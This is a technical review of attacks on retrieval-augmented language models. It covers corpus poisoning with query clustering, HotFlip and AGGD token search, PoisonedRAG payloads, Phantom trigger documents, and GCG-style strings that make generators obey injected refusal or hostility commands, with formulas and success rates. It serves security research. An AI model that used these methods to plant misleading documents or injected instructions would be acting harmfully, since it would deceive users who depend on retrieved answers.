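# Trigger-based and query-clustering attacks on retrieval-augmented language models

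## How retrieved text shapes an answer, and what an attacker can change

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents for each question and a language model answers from them. The documents come from a collection called the corpus or knowledge base, which may be Wikipedia, a company's internal files or part of the web. Developers use RAG because a model on its own can draw only on its training data, which ends at a cutoff date. With RAG, they can update the documents without changing the model.

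An attacker who can add a document to the corpus, for instance by editing a public wiki page, can put text in front of the model when it answers someone else's question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 64 papers whose main subject is an attack on retrieval-augmented systems, and in 42 of them the attacker plants content before the search runs. Many of these attacks target one question at a time. A trigger attack reaches further, because the planted document affects any question that contains a chosen word or phrase and lies dormant otherwise. In a query-clustering attack, the attacker sorts the questions users are likely to ask into groups of similar ones and writes one document for each group.

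### From document to answer

Before any question arrives, a RAG system cuts each document in its corpus into passages, or chunks, short enough to match against a question. In *UniC-RAG*, a paper on attacking many unrelated questions at once, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut a 2023 copy of Wikipedia every 100 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), producing 47,778,385 passages. An attacker's poisoned text has to fit inside one passage, or it may be split across several.

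Next, the retriever converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The retriever is a neural network separate from the one that writes the answer, and it is trained to give a question and the passages that answer it similar embeddings. Some retrievers have one encoder for questions and another for passages, while others use the same one for both.

When a question comes in, the retriever embeds it too and scores the passages against it. The two usual scoring rules are the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and cosine similarity, which divides that sum by the lengths of both arrows so that only direction counts. The two rules can rank passages differently. For a question at (1, 1), a passage at (1, 1) has a dot product of 2 and a passage at (4, 0) has a dot product of 4, so the second passage ranks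 higher. Cosine similarity ranks the first passage higher, with a score of 1 compared to about 0.71. Under dot-product scoring, an attacker can therefore raise a passage's rank by making its embedding longer as well as by bringing its direction closer to the question's.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the rest of the procedure in two lines. For a question q and a corpus D, with E as the encoder and σ as the scoring rule:

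R(q, D) = the k passages p in D with the highest σ(E(q), E(p))

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here F is the generator, the language model that writes the answer y, and P is the developer's standing instruction. The system pastes P, the question and the top-k passages into one prompt. Some systems rerank the candidates first. The number k is small (Geng and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20), so the generator receives only a handful of passages from a corpus of millions. σ does not measure whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

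### Getting retrieved, and changing the answer

An attacker adds a set of passages Γ to the corpus D, turning it into D ∪ Γ, to change the answer y. In *PoisonedRAG*, an attack on individually chosen questions, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) frame this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses Γ to maximise the share of target questions for which F(q, R(q, D ∪ Γ)) equals the attacker's chosen answer. Solving this directly is very hard, especially because their attacker can neither read the corpus nor query the generator, so they split the problem into two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the poisoned passage to reach the top-k for the target question. The generation condition requires the generator to give the attacker's answer when that passage is its only context. They reason that the generator will then probably give the same answer when other passages are present.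 *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a paper on tracing poisoned text, still treats both conditions as necessary.

The goals of getting a passage retrieved and having it change the answer can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question would match it closely but wouldn't change the answer. The usual remedy, which Zou and colleagues introduced and Geng and colleagues adopted, is to join a retrieval part, which brings the passage's embedding close to the question's, end to end with a payload, which changes the answer. The attacker writes the payload first and then adjusts the retrieval part, scoring the whole passage each time because the retriever embeds both pieces together.

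Adversarial passages are retrieved less often when they must also carry the attacker's message. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, optimised 50-token passages purely for retrieval and tested them on Contriever, an open retriever of that period. With ten such passages in the corpus, at least one reached the top 20 for 98.1% of held-out questions. When every passage had to open with a fixed sentence of misinformation, the figure fell to 59.6%, and with a single passage it fell from 84.2% to 11.7%. Most of this drop seems to come from the fixed sentence. A small part is probably due to the constrained passages also starting from blank tokens instead of natural text, which on its own lowered the ten-passage figure by 2.3 points.

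Each condition has its own measure. The retrieval success rate is the share of targeted questions for which at least one poisoned passage reaches the top-k. The attack success rate is the share for which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. If poisoned passages reach the top-k for 90% of questions and the payload works on 80% of those, the attack success rate is 72%, plus any cases where the generator would have produced that output anyway. Readers need to check which measure a paper reports. Zhong and colleagues, for example, use "attack success rate" for the retrieval success rate, and their figures don't measure what a generator would have written.

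### Payloads that state and payloads that command

A payload may present a falsehood as evidence and leave the generator to draw the conclusion, or it may give the generator instructions. The second method is prompt injection, which gets a language model to follow instructions inserted into its input against the wishes of its developer or user. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates the direct form, in which the user types the instruction, from the indirect form, in which the instruction is inside a retrieved document or web page. Document attacks use the indirect form.

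Prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so whoever controls the data can try to pass off part of it as instructions. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that involves typing database commands into a web form. The victim is often the system's own user. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year in a row, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few.

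Researchers disagree about whether an injected instruction makes a good payload. Zou and colleagues preferred false evidence, arguing that plain prompt injection includes nothing to get the text retrieved and that detectors catch instructions easily. Geng and colleagues answered the first objection by adding text that gets the instruction retrieved, and made injection their default payload. They chose it because their attack targets many unrelated questions at once. False evidence has to fit the question it answers, but a single instruction to insert a link, output a harmful command or refuse to answer can serve hundreds of questions.

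### What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

An attacker may have access at four points: the corpus, the query, the retriever's weights (the numbers that training sets) and the generator's weights.

Corpus access usually means only the ability to add documents. Tran and colleagues describe an attacker who can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones, and NIST calls the general capability "resource control". Such access is a modest assumption for public sources. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than these attacks need.

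Query access is harder to get, because in most of these attacks the victim types the question. A trigger attack therefore needs either a word that users will type unprompted or a way to get the trigger into their prompts. Tran and colleagues' AIP attack does the second by hiding a natural-sounding trigger phrase in an instructional prompt.

An attacker with access to a model's weights can train a vulnerability into it. TrojanRAG uses a tampered retriever that fetches the attacker's passages whenever a trigger appears. In BALD, the attacker fine-tunes the generator so that a trigger inside a retrieved passage sets off unsafe behaviour. Both attacks require the victim to install the tampered model, which is a much stronger requirement than indexing a web page.

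Apart from what an attacker can change, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker has white-box access to a model if they can read its weights and compute gradients, which show the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. Otherwise, they have black-box access. One attack can combine the two. Geng and colleagues assume a white-box retriever, a corpus the attacker cannot read, and a generator the attacker may or may not have. Papers also define black-box access differently. Tran and colleagues let a black-box attacker query the retriever and see which documents it returns, while Zou and colleagues allow no queries to the retriever, which makes a successful attack much harder.

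The assumption of a white-box retriever can be realistic because many good retrievers are public. Zou and colleagues point out that ChatRTX, a RAG product from the chip maker NVIDIA, used a downloadable one by default. But an attacker who guesses the wrong retriever may fail completely. When Zhong and colleagues tested passages built for one retriever on a close relative, the success rate was below 0.5%, and the passages did not transfer at all across model families. Their result dates from 2023 and covers a single method, but it shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on knowing which retriever the system uses.

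### Grouping questions with k-means

To cover many questions with few passages, an attacker has to decide which questions each passage will serve. The standard tool is k-means clustering (its k is a number of groups and has nothing to do with the k in top-k). The algorithm places k centres among the question embeddings, assigns each question to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the questions assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Zhong and colleagues run it on a set of sample questions and then optimise one passage per group for the highest average dot product with the questions in it. A line of algebra shows what that passage is aiming at:

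average of E(q) · E(a) over the group = (average of E(q)) · E(a)

The attacker's passage is optimized toward the centre of a group of questions. This works well for a tight group but badly for a scattered one, because a passage can have a high average similarity to the questions and still miss the top-k for those at the edge. K-means also puts no limit on group size. Geng and colleagues saw some groups with more than twenty questions and others with one, and found that passages for the large groups did worse. To fix this, they used a clustering method that keeps the groups close to equal in size.

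### Choosing tokens with HotFlip

The attacker must then find words whose embedding is close to the target. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't raise the score by adjusting one slightly. Testing every replacement is possible but slow. For a 50-token passage and a 30,000-token vocabulary, finding the best single swap takes 1.5 million encoder runs.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a shortcut while looking for single-character changes that fool text classifiers. They run the model forward once and backward once, and use the resulting gradient to estimate the effect of every swap together. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, makes the same comparison: one backward pass stands in for a forward pass per possible swap. In the form that retrieval attacks use, let e(t) be the vector for the token t now in some position, and g the gradient of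 the similarity score s with respect to that vector. Replacing t with t′ then gives

s(after) ≈ s(before) + (e(t′) − e(t)) · g

Since e(t) · g is the same for every candidate, the attacker only needs to find the t′ with the largest e(t′) · g. At each of 5,000 steps, Zhong and colleagues pick a position at random and look for a better token there, averaging this quantity over the questions in a group.

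A two-dimensional example shows how the method works and where it fails. Suppose a passage has two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (0, 3), and the retriever embeds the passage by adding them, which gives (3, 4). The question's embedding is (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8, and its gradient with respect to the passage embedding is (−0.096, 0.072), so a small decrease in the first coordinate or increase in the second would raise the similarity. The attacker considers three replacements for the token at (3, 1).

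| Replacement | Estimated change in score | True change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +0.264 | +0.181 |
| (3, 4) | +0.216 | +0.119 |
| (−3, 1) | +0.576 | 0 |

The formula favours (−3, 1), but that swap leaves the true score unchanged because it moves the passage past the question to the mirror-image position on the other side. The formula's estimate follows a straight line while the true score curves, so the estimate can be wrong for a change as large as a token swap. A careful attacker therefore uses the formula to shortlist candidates, then computes the true score of each, which here would pick (1, 2). With real encoders, the score curves far more than in this example. Tran and colleagues report that Su and colleagues later found that HotFlip explores too few candidates and proposed a more systematic gradient method. Text chosen by these gradient methods tends to read as gibberish, which can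 help defenders detect it.

### Which questions set an attack off

The most useful way to sort these attacks is by the questions that activate them. PoisonedRAG targets one question that the attacker knows in advance. Phantom activates on any question that contains its trigger word. Other attacks, including GASLITE and LIAR, cover a group of similar questions. GASLITE targets everything users might ask about one subject, and LIAR targets a set of questions close in meaning. UniC-RAG targets a broad mix of questions with no common topic. Published classifications group these attacks differently.

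| Attack | What activates it | Geng and colleagues | Tran and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | one known question | single-query | targeted corpus poisoning | knowledge poisoning |
| Phantom | a trigger | backdoor | targeted backdoor, test-time | knowledge poisoning |
| TrojanRAG | a trigger | backdoor | targeted backdoor, training-time | retrieval manipulation |
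| LIAR | a group of similar questions | multiple-query | untargeted corpus poisoning | knowledge poisoning |
| UniC-RAG | a broad mix | universal (their own addition) | untargeted corpus poisoning | knowledge poisoning |

Geng and colleagues sort attacks by the questions that activate them, much as above. Tran and colleagues sort them first by whether they are targeted and then by how they work. Their scheme separates backdoors (behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present) in documents from those in model weights. Geng's single "backdoor" class combines the two, though the difference matters a great deal to anyone defending a system. Tran's scheme handles broad attacks less well. It defines an untargeted attack as one that degrades a system generally, without a predefined response. UniC-RAG's attacker picks a list of questions and one exact outcome for all of them, so the attack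 is untargeted only in the sense that the questions are varied. LIAR falls into the same category, so the scheme doesn't distinguish attacks on one topic from attacks on every topic.

"Corpus poisoning" is the most confusing of these labels because it has two senses. In the broad sense, it covers any attack that adds documents to the corpus, with or without a trigger. Xu and colleagues use "knowledge poisoning" about as broadly, and NIST groups PoisonedRAG and Phantom under "knowledge base poisoning", which it classifies as a kind of indirect prompt injection. In the narrow sense, the term excludes attacks that use triggers. Tran and colleagues introduce backdoors as "unlike" corpus poisoning, even though Phantom's attacker also only inserts a document. Geng and colleagues also use "Corpus Poisoning" as the proper name of Zhong's method. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing attacks,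 so from here on the term means an attack that needs no trigger unless the text says otherwise.

Xu and colleagues' survey also distinguishes attacks on a fixed list of questions known in advance from attacks on questions nobody has asked yet. It groups UniC-RAG with methods that do not assume the exact future question, but in UniC-RAG's main setting the attacker has the actual list, and unseen questions are a harder variant. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 cover attacks on unknown or open-ended targets, including attempts to extract private documents as well as to steer answers. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers address such targets.

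## Corpus poisoning: passages for one question and passages for groups of questions

Researchers who propose a new attack on RAG usually compare it with two older ones. The attack that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023 covers thousands of questions with a few dozen passages, but it gives the attacker almost no control over the answer. PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, lets the attacker control the answer but requires new passages for every question.

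### One passage for each group

Zhong and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the retriever's weights and has a sample of the questions that users ask. For a set of questions Q, the attacker looks for the passage a with the highest average similarity to all of them:

a = the passage a′ that maximises (1/|Q|) · Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a′), summed over every q in Q

E_q and E_p are the retriever's encoders for questions and passages. To use more than one passage, the attacker groups the questions with k-means and solves the same problem once for each group. This step introduced query clustering to corpus poisoning.

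Each search starts from a random passage in the corpus. At every step, the attacker uses HotFlip to shortlist 100 replacements for one token, computes the true similarity of each resulting passage to a batch of 64 questions, and keeps the best. The finished passages are gibberish except for a few words that fit the group's topic. For example, one passage aimed at basketball questions included the names of a team and a player.

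Zhong and colleagues built their passages from the training questions of two standard datasets, Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages) and MS MARCO (8.8 million web passages), and tested them on held-out questions. They attacked Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, and four retrievers trained on questions paired with relevant passages: Contriever-ms (Contriever with further training on MS MARCO), ANCE, and two versions of DPR.

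Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) later reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives the top-20 retrieval success rate on the Natural Questions test questions, with the original figure first and the rerun second.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
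| Contriever-ms | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |
| DPR, several datasets | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.6% / 7.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% |
| DPR, Natural Questions only | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |

One passage is enough to reach most questions on Contriever, which is unusually vulnerable partly because it gives higher scores to passages whose embeddings have very large norms. On ANCE and DPR, a single passage reaches almost no questions, and the attack improves only as the attacker adds more groups. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the original attack reached at least half of the test questions on all five retrievers. A question counts as reached if a poisoned passage is among the top 20 results. Many RAG systems pass only five passages to the generator, so poisoned passages would probably reach the generator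 for fewer questions.

Most of the original results held up in the rerun. The large exception is Contriever-ms, where the rate for one passage rose from 0.5% to 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original paper, but its authors had not replied to them by the time they published. An error in one cell can't fully explain the difference, because all six Contriever-ms figures were higher in the rerun. On MS MARCO, for example, 50 passages reached 95.3% of questions, compared with 34.9% in the original paper. The original paper probably understated how vulnerable this retriever is and overstated how much the extra training protects it.

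In the rerun, generating a single passage took about four hours on one GPU, so 50 passages took about 200 hours. Li and colleagues cut the time per passage to 15 minutes by comparing the passage with the average embedding of a batch of questions instead of with each question separately. This doesn't change the objective under dot-product scoring. Success rates stayed close to the rerun's or rose (from 34.5% to 43.4% on ANCE with 50 passages), although with one passage they varied much more from run to run.

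### Other subjects, other retrievers

An attacker may not know what a system's users ask about. To see how much this matters, Zhong and colleagues built 50 passages from Natural Questions and put them into the corpora of other datasets unchanged. With Contriever as the retriever, at least one of the passages reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions about finance and 97.2% of questions from the forum Quora. The lowest rates were 69.6% on a dataset of debate arguments and 76.1% on one of scientific papers.

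They then checked whether this success came from overlap between the old questions and the new ones. They inserted only the passage built for the group nearest to the test question, instead of all 50. The rate fell slightly on Natural Questions, from 99.4% to 94.2%, but on the scientific papers it fell from 76.1% to 28.6%. Clustering therefore works as intended on familiar questions, where the right group's passage is usually enough, but on unfamiliar subjects much of the success seems to come from having 50 different passages, any of which might happen to rank highly.

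Li and colleagues used no sample questions. Instead, they clustered the passages of the corpus and aimed one poisoned passage at the centre of each cluster. On two small corpora, of 8,674 and 57,638 passages, they added poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of the corpus, no more than a handful. These reached the top 20 results for more than 80% of questions when the retriever was Contriever or Contriever-ms. The same method had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a stronger retriever from 2023.

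Attacking without knowledge of the retriever is much harder. Zhong and colleagues had already found almost no transfer between retrievers. Li and colleagues confirmed this by testing passages built for each of seven retrievers against the other six, and most of the success rates were 0.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that the search follows one model's gradients too closely, and that other models represent the same tokens differently.

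No passage built for Contriever reached the top 20 for any question under BM25, an older search method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Zhong and colleagues also optimised passages for BM25 directly, but these repeated a single word 50 times and never reached the top 20 either. ColBERT, a retriever that keeps a separate embedding for each token, was vulnerable, but less so than most of the others. Fifty passages of 50 tokens each reached 11.5% of questions, and lengthening each passage to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%.

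### A better search for tokens

HotFlip chooses a position in the passage at random. If none of the shortlisted replacements at that position improves the score, the next step may choose the same position and repeat the same work. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) introduces AGGD, a method that replaces the random choice with a systematic one.

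HotFlip and AGGD differ in how they build their shortlists. With a 30-token passage and room for 150 candidates, HotFlip takes the 150 highest-ranked replacements for one position, while AGGD takes the five highest-ranked for each of the 30 positions. If none of them helps, AGGD moves on to the next five for each position. AGGD makes better use of the gradient, whose ranking is rough but informative. In the AGGD paper's measurements, the gradient ranked the best swap first 9% of the time and among the top ten 58% of the time. On Contriever, AGGD's shortlist contained the best candidate in more than 85% of trials and HotFlip's in fewer than 13%.

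AGGD's better shortlist raised the success rate substantially on only one retriever, ANCE. With a single poisoned passage, the rate rose from 65.7% to 80.9% on Natural Questions and from 76.2% to 93.6% on MS MARCO. On Contriever and DPR, AGGD and HotFlip were within about three points of each other. In several cases, AGGD's passages also transferred to new domains no better than HotFlip's. Of the passages built from Natural Questions for Contriever, AGGD's had a lower average success rate in four of five new domains, though the results varied a lot between runs.

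The ANCE figures are far higher than the 1.0% that Zhong and colleagues reported for one passage on the same retriever. Most of the gap probably comes from the test corpus. Su and colleagues sampled 10,000 passages, so a poisoned passage had to outrank far fewer competitors than in the full corpus of 2.7 million. Even random replacements, chosen without any gradient, succeeded on 80.2% of Natural Questions test questions with Contriever and 31.0% with ANCE. The experiment is good evidence that AGGD searches better than HotFlip, but its success rates don't indicate how well either would work against a real corpus.

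### Retrieved, but with no effect on the answer

All of these figures measure retrieval. When Zhong and colleagues opened every passage with a fixed sentence of misinformation, they counted only how often these passages reached the top 20, and concluded that a user would see the message after two or three questions. That is fair for a search engine that displays its results, but a generator can leave an irrelevant sentence out of its answer.

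Zou and colleagues ran passages of this kind, without the misinformation, through a complete RAG system. Almost all of them reached the top five, but the generator gave the attacker's chosen answer for only 1% of questions on Natural Questions, 1% on HotpotQA (a dataset of questions that require combining several facts) and 3% on MS MARCO. Passages containing only the question had similar results. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the original attack had no payload and wasn't designed to produce a particular answer, but it shows that attack success can be close to zero even when retrieval success is very high.

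### PoisonedRAG: a retrieval part and a payload

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker starts with a question and a wrong answer. A language model writes the payload, a text of about 30 words that presents the wrong answer as fact. The attacker then uses a language model to check whether the payload meets the generation condition and, if it fails, generates another, up to 50 attempts. Using GPT-4, Zou and colleagues needed 1.2 to 2.7 attempts per payload on average.

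Without access to the retriever (the black-box version), the attacker uses the question itself as the retrieval part, reasoning that no other text would be more similar to it. With access (the white-box version), the attacker starts from the question and improves it with HotFlip, which takes about 26 seconds per passage.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three datasets, all with short factual answers. For each question, they added five poisoned passages, retrieved the top five passages with Contriever, and generated an answer with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The table shows the attack success rates for the full poisoned passages and for passages that contain only one of the two parts.

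| Dataset | Black-box | White-box | Payload only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 97% | 69% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| MS MARCO | 91% | 90% | 57% | 2% |

The last two columns show how much each part contributes. Without the payload, the attack fails on every dataset. Without the retrieval part, its success rate falls by about a third on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, because many of the passages don't reach the top five results. On HotpotQA, the payload alone is similar enough to the question to be retrieved.

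Access to the retriever's weights brought almost no benefit, which is surprising because Zhong's attack depends on them so heavily. White-box passages reached the top five slightly more often, but Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip sometimes damages the meaning of the text, and that a readable copy of the question helps persuade the generator. The copied question also helps the attack transfer to other retrievers, since any reasonable retriever will rate it as similar to the original. The black-box attack still succeeded on 83% to 100% of questions when Contriever-ms or ANCE replaced Contriever.

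Corpus size also mattered little. In a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box rates were 94% to 100%. Across eight generators, all from 2023 or earlier, they ranged from 88% to 99%.

### What the high success rates depend on

The number of poisoned passages matters far more than any of this. When an attacker inserts five passages for a question and the system retrieves five, the generator usually receives only poisoned text. The main results therefore measure what a model does when nearly all of its evidence supports the wrong answer, and it isn't surprising that the model repeats that answer. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 passages, so that only about a tenth were poisoned, the black-box attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for such a small share of the evidence.

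Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that the five-passage setting is unrealistic. They tested 50 Natural Questions queries in a clean system and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, so five poisoned passages would easily outnumber the relevant ones. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one poisoned passage per question, the black-box version succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions queries, depending on which of four GPT models generated the answer.

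*One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports a similar test on six models, including GPT-4o and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, with success rates between 25% and 69%. The poisoned passage reached the top five in at least 93% of cases, so most of the failures happened at the generation step. The two papers report different rates for some combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o on MS MARCO, one reports 61% and the other 25%, although both used Contriever and retrieved five passages. Neither paper explains the difference, so any single success rate for the one-passage attack should be treated with caution.

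The attack also depends on the user asking roughly the expected question. After Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, the black-box rates dropped to between 79% and 93%, which suggests that the exact wording helps but isn't essential. The drop was larger in *One Shot Dominance*, where three rounds of related dialogue before the target question reduced the one-passage version's rate to between 16% and 27% with GPT-3.5, perhaps because the dialogue contained evidence for the correct answer.

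More complex systems were also harder to attack. Zou and colleagues attacked two RAG designs that assess the retrieved passages before or while answering, and succeeded 70% to 87% of the time. The black-box attack on an agent that alternates between searching and reasoning succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO.

Zou and colleagues' success rates are probably a little inflated, because they count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. When they read the outputs themselves on Natural Questions, the black-box rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. The check supports the method for these models, but an output can mention a false answer in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) warn in *Prevented is Not Protected* that attack success rates can confuse mentioning an answer with endorsing it. This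 may matter more for newer models if they more often point out contradictions in their sources.

None of these tests of PoisonedRAG used a model from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which tested a different attack that needs two coordinated documents. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 tests on GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 on Llama 4. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the choice of generator still matters a lot and that a recent model is not safe by default.

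### Down to one passage per question

Two attacks from 2025 are designed to match the effectiveness of PoisonedRAG's five passages with just one. CorruptRAG, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a passage that names the correct answer and describes it as outdated. It succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across three datasets and four GPT models. AuthChain, introduced in *One Shot Dominance*, uses a passage that covers every element of the question and claims recent support from an authoritative institution. Its average success rates were 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions.

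Both attacks weaken the objection that PoisonedRAG works only because its poisoned passages outnumber the correct ones. A single poisoned passage can override four others if it includes a reason to disregard them. However, the attacks were tested on models from 2025 or earlier, and a payload that depends on the weight a model gives to dates and institutions may work less well on a model with different training.

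### The cost of covering many questions

An attacker who wants to mislead users about one fact needs only a few documents. Covering a whole class of questions with PoisonedRAG takes many more, because the attacker creates passages separately for each question. M questions with N passages each require M × N passages. At five passages per question, covering the 3,452 questions in the Natural Questions test set would take 17,260 passages, equal to about 0.6% of the existing corpus. Zhong and colleagues got adversarial passages retrieved for 99.4% of the same questions on Contriever with only 50 passages, though without controlling the answers.

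Getting the documents into the corpus is a larger problem for the attacker than computing time, and each document is another chance for someone to notice. At 26 seconds each, the white-box passages would take about five days on one machine, and the black-box version needs almost no time beyond writing the payloads.

Passages written for one question also have very little effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, the black-box passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. This precision helps an attacker stay hidden, but every additional question needs its own passages. CorruptRAG and AuthChain would reduce the 17,260 passages to 3,452, but the total would still grow in proportion to the number of questions. Zou and colleagues suggested that an attacker might do better by writing passages for several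 questions at once, but left the idea to future work.

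## Phantom and BadRAG: documents retrieved only when a chosen word appears

An attacker can avoid writing new passages for every question by choosing a word that many questions share. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who plants a single document that reaches the generator whenever a user mentions a certain brand, company or person, whatever else the user asks. The document otherwise has no effect, so someone who tests the system with questions that don't mention that name will probably not notice it.

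Phantom's triggers are "natural" because users supply them when they ask about subjects such as Netflix or the iPhone. In AgentPoison, the attacker instead searches for an artificial trigger that suits the retriever.

Chaudhari and colleagues mainly consider a RAG system that runs on the victim's computer and searches the victim's files. The attacker gets a file onto that computer through spam, targeted phishing or a malicious download, and doesn't need to see any of the other files.

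As in PoisonedRAG, the poisoned passage combines a part that gets it retrieved with a payload. The payload always includes a command, such as an instruction to refuse, and sometimes a string of tokens that makes the generator more likely to follow the command.

### Phantom's loss: the same questions with and without the trigger

The attacker collects questions that don't contain the trigger and makes a second copy of each with the trigger added at the end. This gives n pairs that differ only in the trigger. For a passage p, questions q and a trigger t, the attacker minimises

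L = (1/n) · Σ [ sim(E(p), E(q)) − sim(E(p), E(q + t)) ]

The loss is low when the passage is unlike the plain questions and similar to the same questions with the trigger.

To see why the difference between the two scores matters, suppose a question has the embedding (2, 0) and adding the trigger moves it to (2, 1). The retriever scores passages by dot product, and a passage needs more than 5 to reach the top-k.

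| Passage embedding | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Loss | When it reaches the top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 1) | 8 | 9 | −1 | always |
| B: (1, 4) | 2 | 6 | −4 | only with the trigger |
| C: (−3, 4) | −6 | −2 | −4 | never |

Phantom's loss favours B over A because B's score depends far more on the trigger. A has the highest score on triggered questions, but it also reaches the top-k without the trigger, so it would disrupt ordinary questions and reveal the attack.

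Passage C has the same loss as B but never reaches the top-k, because the loss measures only the gap between the two scores, not how high they are. An attacker therefore still has to check that the finished passage scores higher than the legitimate ones.

Under dot-product scoring, the loss simplifies to

L = −E(p) · Δ, where Δ is the average of E(q + t) − E(q)

Δ is the average shift that the trigger word causes in a question's embedding. Phantom's attacker aims a passage in the direction of this shift, whereas Zhong and colleagues aim theirs at the centre of a group of questions.

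The attacker finds the tokens by starting from blank ones and improving them one position at a time with HotFlip. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried a simpler method, repeating the trigger word and adding the command, but the passage never reached the top five for any of the three triggers they tested. The optimised text has to be fairly long. In a test on Contriever with Xbox as the trigger, the retrieval success rate was about 18% with 32 tokens, 44% with 64 and 96% with 128.

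### Getting the generator to follow the command

Some generators do not follow a bare command in a retrieved passage, particularly when the command conflicts with their safety training. To attack these generators, Chaudhari and colleagues extend Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding token strings that make a language model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

GCG applies much the same idea as HotFlip to the generator. The attacker picks the opening words of the desired response and searches for a string that makes them more likely:

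L = −Σ log Pr(desired opening | question and retrieved passages), summed over a set of questions with the trigger

At each step, the attacker tries a batch of random swaps from gradient-based shortlists and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Once the model produces the opening, it tends to continue in the same way.

GCG changes one token per step. Phantom's version, Multi Coordinate Gradient, changes several at once and halves the number after each step, down to a minimum of two. This mainly makes the attack faster. After four steps, its passages succeeded on 79% to 87% of questions, compared with 76% to 77% for GCG. After eight steps, the two methods were within three percentage points of each other on all three triggers.

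Even without the string, all four generators in the main tests followed a command to refuse. Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B also followed a command to express hostility towards the trigger, but Vicuna-7B and Gemma-7B often did not. Adding a 16-token string raised the attack's average success rate on each of those two by about 39 points. Producing insults and threats took much more work, with a 128-token string and 128 steps. Tran and colleagues list Phantom as an attack that requires white-box access to both models, but for the easier goals the attacker doesn't need access to the generator's weights.

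A string optimised for one generator often made the attack less effective on another. The hostile command alone worked on Vicuna-7B for 57% of Amazon questions, 17% of LeBron James questions and 68% of Xbox questions. Adding a string optimised for Gemma-7B changed these rates to 29%, 23% and 47%. A string optimised for Vicuna-7B also lowered the success rate on Gemma-7B for two of the three triggers. Much of the success across generators seems to come from the command itself, although Chaudhari and colleagues present the nonzero rates as evidence that the attack transfers.

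### Refusals need a baseline

The main tests used Contriever to retrieve the top five passages from the MS MARCO corpus. For each trigger, Chaudhari and colleagues selected 25 real queries that already contained the word, and averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds. The generators were small open models from 2023 and 2024.

The table gives each trigger's refusal rate before the attack and then under attack, rounded to whole percentages.

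| Generator | iPhone | Netflix | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 52% / 93% | 51% / 87% | 51% / 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13% / 88% | 33% / 97% | 16% / 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 49% / 80% | 57% / 85% | 57% / 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% / 75% | 12% / 93% | 19% / 81% |

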